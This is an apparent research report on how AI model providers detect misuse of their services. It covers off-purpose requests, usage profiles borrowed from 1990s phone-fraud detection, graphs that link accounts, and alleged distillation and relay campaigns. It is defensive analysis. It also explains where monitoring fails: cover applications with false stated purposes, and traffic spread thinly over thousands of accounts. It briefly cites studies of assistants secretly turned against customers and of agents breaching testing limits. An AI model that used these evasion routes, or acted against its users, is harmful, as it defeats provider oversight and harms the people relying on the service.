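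Results for text may not carry over to models that also read images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested such models and found that, in many settings, they refused only 0% to 3% of out-of-scope questions when given instructions in the prompt.

A refusal is useful to a provider even when no harm was likely, because it appears in the log and is easy to count. If the assistant answers the programming question instead, the provider needs a classifier to find the request.

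### From off-purpose use to misuse

A provider that searches for misuse by looking for off-purpose requests relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The provider knows the application's declared purpose.
2. It can recognise requests that fall outside that purpose.
3. Such requests are evidence of misuse.

The provider usually learns the purpose from the system prompt, so a prompt with little detail can leave the purpose unclear. Lei and colleagues tested models with only the first paragraph of each system prompt, then added paragraphs one at a time, up to eight. Qwen-3 30B refused 29.76% of plain off-topic questions with one paragraph and 82.29% with all eight. A classifier would presumably also do worse with less of the prompt. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of an off-topic request is almost meaningless under a prompt like "Chat about anything".

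The prompts from AgentBuilder described the application's job better than they set its limits, so a provider may often know what an application is for without knowing what else its developer would tolerate. A provider also can't guess some limits from the application's subject. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss current weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. They want Claude to follow such an instruction even without a stated reason. A passenger who asks whether it is raining in Lisbon has raised a forbidden topic but has not misused the assistant.

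Cover applications are a more serious problem for the first premise, because the suspect writes the text that the provider checks use against. A careless developer might keep the recipe assistant's system prompt while requesting fraudulent invoices, and a classifier would catch the mismatch. A more careful developer would describe the application as a billing assistant for a food wholesaler, so every invoice would fit. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) showed early on that an attacker could easily publish a malicious chatbot that looked helpful.

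An application's public description can be false even when its system prompt is accurate. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants whose owners have secretly instructed them to work against the customer, who then receives fluent but harmful advice that fits the system prompt. A provider might catch this by comparing the system prompt with the developer's public description. This is probably a better use of a classifier than checking customers' questions. The comparison would fail if the developer had written both to match.

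The second premise holds fairly well when users are not hiding anything. The disguised exam questions show that a determined user can borrow an assistant's vocabulary, though that takes some effort for every request. Software for repackaging access may be easier to spot, because a long set of instructions for a coding tool would look very strange in an unrelated conversation, such as one about leeks. On 794 of the 1,588 inference paths that Hou and colleagues traced, the code rebuilt prompts or conversation histories to fit the free service. On 210 it also turned the model's text into *tool calls*, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software.

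Ordinary digressions are harder to classify because there may be no right answer. A passenger might ask an airline's assistant to rebook a cancelled flight and then to draft an email telling her boss she'll be late. Some airlines would be happy for the assistant to write the email, while others would rather not pay for it. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, treats off-topic questions as a normal part of conversation and advises steering the customer back to the subject.

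Digressions also weaken the third premise. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) defines misuse as any use that violates an application's intended purpose, which makes the premise true by definition. But then the passenger's email is misuse too, and finding it achieves very little. If misuse instead means use that a provider would want to stop, whether off-purpose use is evidence of misuse depends on how often misusers and other users each go outside the application's purpose.

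Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 1,000 is misuse in this narrower sense, and that half of misuse requests and 2% of legitimate requests are off purpose. Among 100,000 requests, there would be 50 off-purpose requests from misusers and 1,998 from everyone else. An off-purpose request would be about 25 times as likely to be misuse as a request picked at random, but roughly 98% of off-purpose requests would still be innocent. If the application were more permissive and 10% of legitimate requests were off purpose, more than 99% of off-purpose requests would be innocent.

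An off-purpose request can even be weak evidence that a user is honest. A scammer using a translation app needs translations, while honest users sometimes ask it for a joke or a packing list.

In security testing, a client may permit attacks on some of its computers and forbid them on others. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect such limits by running each task first without them and then with them. The benchmark examines the whole record of what the agent did as well as whether it completed the task, because an agent can break the limits and still fail. An off-topic classifier would miss these violations because every step concerns security testing. To detect them, a provider would need the list of permitted computers, which may be in a contract it has never seen.

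The declared purpose is more useful for interpreting requests that already look dangerous. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a user asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email, supposedly to test security. A firm that trains employees to recognise phishing might need dozens of such emails, and a check on content alone would flag those too. The excuse is much less believable in a travel assistant, so a reviewer with time to check only one of the two accounts should probably choose that one.

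## Usage profiles, from telephone fraud to model accounts

A reviewer would probably want to know what the travel assistant was doing last month before asking its developer about phishing emails. A *usage profile* is a statistical summary of how an account, application or end user normally behaves, and a program can compare each new day's activity with it. The developer doesn't need to have described the application honestly, or at all, for this comparison to be made. Phone companies developed much of the method in the 1990s, when thieves were making calls on other people's accounts.

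### Cloned phones

When Fawcett and Provost published *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), mobile phones regularly broadcast two unencrypted numbers that identified the customer's account. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could pick up these numbers and program them into a second phone, and the network would bill the customer for both phones' calls. Fawcett and Provost called this *superimposition fraud* because the thief's calls are added to the customer's own. Someone who steals a developer's API key or runs a script against a recipe assistant's endpoint does much the same thing.

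Fawcett and Provost, who worked for the phone company NYNEX, had no success classifying calls one at a time, partly because whether a call is suspicious depends on the account. Suppose half of a company's customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use cloned New York phones in Los Angeles and cloned Los Angeles phones in New York. The city a call is made from doesn't help detect fraud when all calls are pooled, but within a single account it distinguishes the thief's calls from the customer's. Similarly, code is ordinary in a programming assistant's traffic but rare in a recipe assistant's. Honest customers also make a strange call now and then, so the researchers had their system judge a full day of an account's calls together, a unit they called an account-day.

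The system first learned rules that mark fraud, using more than 500,000 calls from 879 accounts in the New York area. Labels showed which calls the company had credited back to customers as fraudulent. Within each account, a program looked for conditions that separated the thief's calls from the owner's. In one example, a call from the Bronx at night had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and a selection step reduced these to 99, favouring those found in many accounts.

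A rule about the Bronx at night may work well for a customer in Connecticut, but it would cause constant false alarms for someone who lives in the Bronx. The second step therefore turned each rule into *monitors*, which measure how much a particular customer normally does what the rule describes. One kind of monitor records the largest number of matching calls on any day of a 30-day profiling period, and later signals when a day exceeds it. The other kind records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the daily minutes spent on matching calls. For each later day it calculates

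output = (minutes − μ) / σ, if minutes > μ

output = 0, otherwise

This is a *standard score*, the number of standard deviations by which a figure exceeds its average. If a customer averages five minutes a night calling from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. A night with three minutes, which is below the average, scores zero. If a customer never made such calls during the profiling period, the standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible, so the monitor reports the minutes instead.

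With two kinds of monitor for each of 99 rules, the system had 198 monitors, and it kept the 11 that were most useful together. The last step was to learn how to combine them. The system raises an alarm when

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₁m₁₁ ≥ θ

where each m is a monitor's output, each w is a weight, and θ is the threshold. It learned the weights from 10,000 labelled account-days and then adjusted θ to keep costs low. Fawcett and Provost estimated that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute.

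They tested the system on 5,000 account-days from other customers, of which 20% contained fraud, and repeated the test ten times with different random selections.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost per 5,000 account-days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm every day on every account | 20% | $20,000 |
| Never alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Calls that overlap, or are too far apart for one traveller | 82% | $17,578 |
| Unusually high total usage | 88% | $6,938 |
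| Best single learned monitor | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods together | 90% | $6,557 |
| Learned system | 92% | $5,403 |
| Learned system plus hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 |

The costs are more informative than the accuracies, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 80% of the time. The learned system cut costs by 70% compared with doing nothing, while the most obvious monitor, watching for high usage, cut them by 62%. Fawcett and Provost warned that this monitor's cost might be understated, because customers who suddenly use their phones a lot are often the company's best customers, and annoying them costs more than $5. Overlapping calls were rarely wrong as a sign of fraud, but most days with fraud had none.

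An earlier version of the work, *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling* (1996), reported the opposite result, with the hand-built detector winning by 94% to 91%. Fawcett and Provost later discovered that some of that detector's methods had come from a study whose accounts overlapped with their test accounts. Once they kept the two sets of accounts apart, the hand-built detector, which by then used more methods, fell to 90%. They also caught a subtler mistake. A few odd values in the call records seemed to predict fraud extremely well, but the company's crediting process had added them after the fraud was discovered. A model provider that trained a detector on accounts it had already suspended could easily make the same mistake.

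The monitors should carry over well to model accounts, because they need only a record of ordinary use. The rules and weights are harder to carry over. NYNEX could learn them from calls its customers disputed, but few people report misuse of a model, so a provider might have to choose many of the rules and weights by hand.

### The account's past and its peers

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reviews methods used by banks, phone companies and others. Nearly all of these methods compare what an account does with what would be expected from its own past or from similar accounts.

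*Break point analysis* uses the account's own past. It compares a recent period with an earlier one and looks for a sudden change. According to Phua, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research*, earlier work by Bolton and Hand recommended the t-statistic for detecting large changes in a cardholder's spending. In its usual form this is

t = (recent mean − earlier mean) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

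where s is the standard deviation of the daily figures, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days in the two periods. Suppose the recipe assistant averages 20,000 requests a day for 28 days and 22,000 for the next seven, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Every day of that busy week could be just one standard deviation high, which is nothing unusual. But t is about 2.4 for the week as a whole, and chance alone would produce such a week only about once in a hundred, if the days were independent. They aren't quite, because a recipe that becomes popular on Monday is often still popular on Tuesday.

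*Peer group analysis* compares an account with others that have behaved similarly in the past. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2008) describes a version for credit cards that flags an account if its behaviour later moves far from that of its group. This helps when something affects every account. For example, American recipe assistants presumably all get busier in late November for Thanksgiving. Comparing each assistant's usage with its own usage in October might flag all of them, while comparing the assistants with each other would flag only one whose usage rose far more than the rest or didn't rise at all.

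Comparing an account with its peers is also more likely to reveal a cover application than comparing it with its own past. Bolton and Hand distinguish superimposed fraud from *subscription fraud*, in which the fraudster opens the account, often under a false identity, and every call on it is fraudulent. A cover application resembles subscription fraud, except that its developer pays the bill. If it has written fraudulent invoices since its first day, it can keep writing them without departing from its profile.

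Whether an account looks unusual then depends largely on how the provider chooses its peers. Weston and colleagues' method groups accounts by behaviour, which would put a fake recipe assistant that writes invoices among genuine billing tools, where it would look ordinary. Grouping by declared purpose would put it among recipe assistants, where it would stand out. However, that lets the developer choose the group, and a careful developer would declare a billing tool.

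A comparison with an account's own past also requires a decision about how much of the past to use. Burge and Shawe-Taylor, in *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, kept two profiles for each phone, one for recent calls and one for its longer history. They first boiled down a large sample of calls to 110 typical ones, which differed in start time and length. Each profile is a list of proportions over these typical calls that add up to one. If v describes the latest call in the same way, the recent profile C and the history H change as follows:

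C ← 0.9 C + 0.1 v

H ← 0.98 H + 0.02 C

The latest call makes up a tenth of the recent profile, and its influence on that profile halves about every seven calls. The history changes much more slowly, though it too will eventually follow a customer whose habits change. The phone company doesn't have to store or search old calls to do this, because the two lists already contain what it needs. An alarm depends on the distance between the lists,

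d = Σ (√Cᵢ − √Hᵢ)²

which is zero if they are identical and two if they have nothing in common.

In a first trial in 1997 with data from the British network Vodafone, the method caught 75% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged 4% of the honest customers. The false alarms were less of a problem than the figure suggests, because they mostly came at the bottom when the researchers ranked the alarms by severity. But Vodafone had already barred every fraudster in the trial for overlapping calls, and thieves who avoided overlaps might behave differently. One alarm came from a sudden drop in activity, which can happen after a theft because a thief is unlikely to check the owner's voicemail.

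The same calculation works for the topics of requests. Say the recipe assistant's history is 90% recipes, 9% other kitchen questions and 1% code, and today's figures are 86%, 10% and 4%. The distance is only about 0.01 on a scale that runs to two, although the share of code has quadrupled. If half of today's requests were code, with the other two topics shrinking in proportion, the distance would be about 0.45. An overall distance is therefore useful for detecting that an application has turned into something else, but a monitor for code alone would detect the smaller change much sooner.

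### Misuse indicators for AI services

Javadi and colleagues brought these ideas to AI services in 2020. In their design, one component gathers the provider's records and a second checks them for misuse indicators. Some of these come from knowing how people might misuse a particular service. The researchers gave five for face recognition and related image services:

- a high rate of requests for face detection
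- a large number of faces in one image or video
- a large number of different faces over time
- many attempts to find the same person in images from different settings
- objects from a prohibited list, such as protest placards.

The first three could indicate surveillance of a whole population, and the fourth that someone is tracking an individual. Placards are more revealing alongside faces, since a customer who repeatedly looks for both in the same images may be monitoring protests. A provider would have to compare records from its object-recognition and face-recognition services to see this. All five also have innocent explanations. For example, a company that sorts wedding photographs sends many images of faces.

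Amazon already limited its service to 100 faces per image, and Microsoft limited how fast customers could send requests for faces. Javadi and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon's limit was related to surveillance. A provider can count requests without opening any images, but to count different people it has to process their faces, which raises legal difficulties.

The researchers suggested looking for unusual patterns to detect misuse that nobody has foreseen. For example, a customer might suddenly use face recognition far more than before, or combine it with another service for the first time. A provider could also compare customers with each other, assuming that most of them behave properly.

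A year later, in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues tested two of these ideas with *clustering*, which groups similar items without using labels. A face-recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers, and the lists for one person are similar. Clustering these lists showed promise for estimating how many different people a customer was looking for without knowing their names. The researchers also clustered customers by how they used the services, and found common patterns as well as accounts that fitted none of them.

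Accounts outside the clusters are an obvious place to start, but a provider shouldn't assume that the accounts inside them are legitimate. Hundreds of relays running the same public software could form their own cluster. This would also make peer group analysis less effective, because each relay would be compared with many similar accounts.

### What to measure in a wrapper's traffic

Detecting misuse of language models requires different indicators, although some of the phone companies' measurements still apply. The best single monitor in Fawcett and Provost's system detected evening calls from customers who didn't normally make them. A wrapper's hours of use are just as easy to record.

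| Feature | How misuse might change it | Does the provider need the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | A script or relay adds traffic | No |
| Hours of use | A script keeps running when the usual users are asleep | No |
| Prompt length | A coding tool sends long instructions and whole files | No, because bills already depend on it |
| Topic mix | A relay's customers ask about everything | Yes |
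| Share of code | Someone is using the wrapper as a programming tool | Yes |
| Stability of the system prompt | A new use of the account brings new instructions | Yes, but only briefly |
| Variety of end users | Thousands of people appear behind a small application, or one person sends most of its requests | Not if the developer sends identifiers; otherwise yes, to compare languages and writing styles |

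The provider often needs the text of a request only while handling it. A classifier can flag requests that contain code, and the provider can then keep a daily count and discard the text. The provider can also store a hash of the system prompt and compare it with the next day's hash. But many developers insert the date or the user's name into the prompt, which changes the hash, so the provider would first have to separate the fixed part from the rest.

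Prompt length may be the most useful of the features that can be measured without reading the text. Suppose a typical request from the recipe assistant, including the system prompt, is 600 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which providers usually measure use). Someone connects a coding tool that sends 100 requests a day of 20,000 tokens each. The number of requests rises by half a percent, too little to notice, but the average length rises from 600 tokens to nearly 700. The average would also rise if the developer added a page of Christmas recipes to the system prompt, but then every request would be slightly longer, whereas the coding tool adds a few very long ones.

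Misuse is easier to measure in some specialised services. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* gives the example of clinics that use a paediatric diagnostic model on elderly patients. If each request has a field for the patient's age, a very simple program can find these cases, but chat messages have no such field. For agents, the provider can record more than the messages. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* covers logging the tools an agent uses and the sequence of prompts behind its work.

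Narrow applications should be easier to profile than general ones. Bolton and Hand mention people who keep one credit card for petrol and another for the supermarket, which means an unusual type of purchase on either card can trigger an alarm. A recipe assistant is like the petrol card, while a general writing assistant is more like a card used for everything. A relay could add requests on fifty subjects to the writing assistant's traffic without changing its mix of topics much.

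### Two unusual days

Suppose the recipe assistant, which usually sends 20,000 requests a day with 1% code, sends 26,000 one Saturday, and on another day 4% of its requests contain code. With its usual standard deviations of 2,000 requests and 0.3 percentage points, the standard scores are

(26,000 − 20,000) / 2,000 = 3

(4 − 1) / 0.3 = 10

If daily volume followed a bell curve, this account would have a day at least as busy as that Saturday about once every two years. A provider with 10,000 similar accounts would see 13 or 14 of them reach that level on an average day, even without any misuse. The actual number would be higher, because holidays, advertising and television programmes produce busy days more often than a bell curve predicts.

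Chance does not plausibly explain a score of 10, so something has almost certainly changed. On a day with the usual volume, 4% means 800 requests with code, which is 600 more than normal. Several causes could produce the same score. Someone may have connected a programming tool to the assistant. The developer may have added a button that turns a recipe into a web page, or a cooking blogger may have shown readers how to get a shopping list as a spreadsheet formula. The provider may also have updated its classifier, which now mistakes formatted ingredient lists for code.

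A reviewer would need to look at the other features. If one end user sent the 600 extra requests at a steady rate all night, a script is likely. If 500 people sent one or two each, all starting the morning the system prompt changed, the developer has probably released something new. If other recipe assistants show the same jump, the classifier is the first thing to check.

If both figures had occurred on the same day, the assistant would have sent 1,040 requests with code. That is 840 more than usual, but only 14% of the 6,000 extra requests, so a single coding script would be a poor explanation for the whole increase. The figures would be consistent with a busy Saturday and a separate burst of programming, or with a relay whose customers ask about many things.

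Misuse can also barely change one of the scores. A relay that added 1,000 programming requests a day would raise the volume by half a standard deviation, well within the normal range, but it would raise the share of code to about 5.7%, a score of nearly 16. This is a good reason to have several specific monitors, even though monitoring for high usage alone worked so well against telephone fraud.

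The scores depend on accurate standard deviations. If a provider treated requests as independent and used a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points for code, a day with 1.3% code would score more than 4. But the assistant's real spread is wide enough that about one day in six has at least 1.3% code, so the provider would send reviewers to the recipe assistant every week. Measuring the spread from the account's own record is much safer.

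### Accounts with little or no history

Fawcett and Provost chose only customers with at least 30 days of use before any fraud. A model provider can't wait a month before checking a new account, and it can't be sure that the first month's use will be legitimate.

At first, a provider can compare a new account with similar ones. Bolton and Hand note that people with their first credit card tend to use it cautiously, while people moving a debt from another card do not. New wrappers probably differ in the same way. A hobbyist's recipe assistant may send 50 requests in its first week, while an established company switching providers may send 20,000 on its first day. A provider that compared the company with hobbyists would flag a valuable new customer, so it would help to ask new developers whether they are bringing an existing product.

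One common way to combine the two sources is a weighted average:

expected volume = (n × account's mean + k × group's mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days the account has been active, and k is the number of days after which the account's own record counts as much as the group's. Suppose k is 10, new recipe assistants average 2,000 requests a day, and this one averages 6,000. The expected volume is about 3,300 after five days and 5,000 after 30 days, when the account's own record has three-quarters of the weight. In a cover application, the account's usual behavior is what the provider needs to detect, so the provider should keep comparing the account with its peers even after it has a long history.

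Fixed rules can catch some extreme cases from the first day. Burge and Shawe-Taylor give the example of a new phone customer who makes long international calls one after another and may be selling calls to other people. The equivalent for a model is a new account that sends as many requests as it can, day and night, in a dozen languages. The account may be a relay or a licensed reseller, but it should be easy to check whether it has a reseller's contract.

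Accounts that stay small are harder to profile, and the two phone studies disagree about them. Fawcett and Provost thought that profiling often works well for people who rarely use their phones, because unusual behaviour stands out. Burge and Shawe-Taylor found that such customers' profiles could become unstable and show changes that weren't real, and they doubted that the comparison was much use. Both are probably right about what they measured. A large rise in total use is obvious on a quiet account, but the mix of calls varies mostly by chance. If a wrapper sends 20 requests a day, two questions about code make up 10% of its traffic, which is about four standard deviations above an average of 1% even if every request is independent. The provider could reasonably add up several weeks of use before calculating any percentages.

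### What providers say they do

Microsoft gives the fullest public description of monitoring by pattern. It scores each customer on harmful content, signs of intent, whether the problem is growing and how urgent it seems. A language model usually reviews a sample of the flagged prompts and answers first, and Microsoft's staff may look at them if the automated review's confidence is too low. Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can normally explain or fix the problem before losing access. If the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft may suspend the customer without that chance. In October 2025, Microsoft extended the document describing this data handling from OpenAI's models to a larger group it calls Azure Direct Models.

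Microsoft can also give each end user an abuse score between zero and one, and a record of how it has changed. The developer has to send an identifier with each request and set up a database for the results. Microsoft advises developers to check the score against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone. This suits an honest developer trying to find one abusive user among thousands.

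All of Microsoft's published examples concern harmful content or attempts to break the model's safety rules. A recipe assistant that suddenly answered 800 harmless programming questions would probably keep the same score, and so might a cover application that wrote polite, well-formatted invoices. Microsoft may also compare each account's topics and habits with its past activity, but the company's public description doesn't mention this.

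Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes something closer to break point analysis. The customer gets a security alert when an account takes an administrative action on AI services for the first time, or for the first time in a long while. This could reveal a thief changing the settings on a stolen account. The alert covers administrative actions and not the content of prompts, so it would miss a thief who only used the model.

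Anthropic has said less about its methods. Its *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, from 2024 or earlier, describes tracking metrics on users and customers who break its rules, with automatic action or a review when these cross certain thresholds. OpenAI also relies on a pattern over time when it warns organisations whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk. Both patterns consist of apparent violations, whereas a usage profile would cover everything an account normally does.

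A brief search of research preprints found no 2025 or 2026 test of usage profiles on a provider's real traffic, though providers may well have run such tests privately. Bolton and Hand complained of the same shortage in fraud research, where companies rarely release data and a detailed description of a method can help criminals avoid it. The best measured results are still from phone calls in the 1990s, and they are a poor basis for predicting how many misused model accounts a similar system would catch.

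A good test would also take a lot of work. The provider would need to tune the detector on one set of accounts and test it on another, as Fawcett and Provost learned to do. It would also need to review a random sample of accounts that raised no alarm, to find misuse the detector had missed. If one unflagged account-day in 1,000 contained misuse, reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 account-days to find ten cases, even if they recognised every case they saw.

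## Linking many accounts to one actor, and one account to many users

Usage profiles of accounts work best when each account belongs to one customer with fairly steady habits. But an actor can spread its work over hundreds of accounts, so that each shows little activity. An account can also carry requests from many people, so that one abuser's requests are a small part of an ordinary-looking total. A relay usually creates both problems, because it sends many customers' requests through many accounts.

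Spreading requests across many accounts is very effective against account profiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes almost 300,000 requests, sent from 5,380 accounts over ten days, to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, and a hobbyist testing a recipe assistant could easily send more.

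### Accounts as a graph

To find the actor behind such accounts, a provider can build a *graph* in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a feature suggesting common control. Accounts linked directly or through other accounts form a group, and reviewers judge the group's traffic together. Moonshot's 5,380 low-traffic accounts would then be judged as one customer sending about 30,000 requests a day.

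| Shared feature | Why one actor's accounts may share it | Why strangers' accounts may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | One person pays for all of them | A freelancer or agency pays for several clients |
| Network address | One server sends all the requests | An office, a university or a VPN (a service that hides its users' own addresses) puts many people behind one address |
| Timing | One program divides the work among the accounts | People in one time zone keep similar hours |
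| Near-identical prompts | The same software writes them | Many people use one public tool or copy one tutorial |

Similar timing alone doesn't show that two accounts belong to the same actor. Two recipe assistants in the same country will both be busy before dinner, so their hourly counts rise and fall together even if their developers have no connection. A provider would first have to subtract the pattern that all such assistants share and then compare what is left.

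Near-identical prompts are easier to measure. One common method breaks each prompt into every run of five consecutive words and calculates

similarity = runs found in both prompts / different runs found in either

Two 104-word prompts that differ by one word in the middle each contain 100 five-word runs, and the changed word appears in five of them. The prompts therefore share 95 of 105 distinct runs, a similarity of about 0.90. Two unrelated prompts would score close to zero.

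How much a shared feature proves depends on how rare it is among strangers. Let m be the chance that two accounts run by the same actor share the feature, and u the chance that two unrelated accounts do. Then

odds after = odds before × (m₁ / u₁) × (m₂ / u₂) × …

with one fraction for each feature that matches. Suppose one actor controls 500 of a provider's 100,000 accounts. If the provider picks two accounts at random, the odds that both belong to this actor are about 1 to 40,000. A shared network address with m = 0.5 and u = 0.001 multiplies the odds by 500, which still leaves them at only 1 to 80. Near-identical prompts, with m = 0.8 and u = 0.002, multiply them by another 400, and the odds become 5 to 1 in favour. (All these figures are invented.)

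The multiplication assumes that the features are independent, and often they aren't. Students on the same programming course use the same campus network and start from the same example prompt. Once the provider knows that two of their accounts share a network, matching prompts add little evidence that one person is using both, so the true odds are much lower than 5 to 1.

### Chains of weak links

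A link with odds of 5 to 1 is right about 83% of the time, which may be good enough to justify looking at two accounts. Those odds are much less useful for a chain of links. If the errors are independent, the chance that every link is right is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, for five links and 16% for ten. Yet a program that only collects connected groups will put the first and last accounts together however long the chain is.

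Strangers can end up in one group even when every link is correct. For example, the recipe assistant's developer once let a freelancer pay for the first month, and the freelancer's card also pays for a flower shop's chatbot. The shop's owner uses the same VPN as a student, and the student and a relay both use a prompt copied from the same public tutorial. These links put the recipe developer in the same group as the relay, though they have nothing to do with each other, and suspending the whole group would also shut down the flower shop's chatbot.

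The problem also gets worse with size. With 100,000 accounts there are about five billion pairs. If the program wrongly linked only one pair in 50,000, it would draw 100,000 false lines, an average of two per account. In a network with c random lines per account, the share S of accounts that fall into one giant group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

For c = 2 this gives S ≈ 0.80, so about 80,000 accounts would form a single group. If the program wrongly linked one pair in 200,000, c would be 0.5 and the largest group of unrelated accounts would probably contain only a few dozen. A fairly small change in the rule therefore determines whether the groups are meaningful. In practice, false links are less evenly spread, since a popular VPN address may connect thousands of accounts at once, which makes a huge group more likely.

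A provider can reduce the damage by ignoring features that very many accounts share and by requiring two different kinds of evidence for each line. It can also look for bridges, which are single lines whose removal would split a group in two, and review the two halves separately. The freelancer's card is a bridge. Reviewers may still use a link too weak to justify a ban to decide where to look next.

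### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

The largest published cases of account linking concern *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms prohibit using its models to train competing ones, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges were sent through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole campaign.

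The signals resembled those in the table above. DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as a sign that a program was dividing work among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and this variety made them harder to link. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest developers also switch quickly, but they don't normally coordinate the switch with each other.

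Individual prompts revealed very little. One example Anthropic gave was a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any consultancy might write. It was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Shared payment cards and coordinated timing can show that accounts are coordinated, but not which company is using them. Anthropic identified the companies largely from request metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides its text. It reported that this metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own systems.

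Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check its attributions. The claim that the accounts were coordinated seems fairly safe, because a provider sees payments, timing and prompts directly. Identifying the companies behind the accounts depends more on evidence that only Anthropic has seen. Linking errors would also affect the totals, since each account wrongly added to a group adds all its traffic to that group's total. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time of publication.

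### Rival services that answered with Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used the 5,380 accounts to silently forward some of its own customers' requests to Claude, then shown those customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and most of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic also said Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

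Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing something similar more selectively. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, tagged the people using them, and relayed some of those people's requests to Opus. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to make training data, without using Claude to answer those customers.

If the allegations are right, Kimi was briefly a wrapper in the sense used here, and Anthropic was a provider that Kimi's customers didn't know they had. One of these customers was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained internal code and working passwords from several firms. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. It also doesn't explain how it established that customers saw Claude's answers. A follow-up message that contained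 Claude's previous answer and complained about it would be good evidence, because the customer must have read the answer to complain.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not replied to a question sent outside office hours, according to 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026). Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of the largest distillation campaign, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The day before Anthropic's report appeared, China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation groundless. Its statement, carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), described distillation as a normal practice that American firms also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate. However,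 the ministry was responding to US government announcements and did not discuss companies that pass live customers to a rival's model.

In July, the White House's Michael Kratsios made a related claim, that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Moonshot employee replied that, by his dates, this would have meant building a leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Anthropic's September report is much more specific than the July claim, but readers still have to trust its attributions.

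Average daily activity per account differed greatly between campaigns. The last column below shows this average, calculated by dividing Anthropic's counts by the number of accounts and days.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
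| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

Even 280 requests a day might not look unusual, because a coding agent sends a new request at almost every step and one busy programmer could reach that figure. Alibaba's 850 requests a day would be high for one person but low for a popular application.

Alibaba's accounts also show that linking accounts doesn't always identify who is using them. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 in the first, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts had also been carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies apparently bought access from the same proxy services. A graph built from cards and addresses would correctly group these accounts, but the group belongs to the proxy seller, not to Alibaba.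 If a reviewer attributed every request in the group to Alibaba, its total would include the other two companies' traffic.

### The relay market

Relays, which Chinese customers call transfer stations, resell access to AI models. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan through ordinary payment apps, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that about six tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and ChatGPT.

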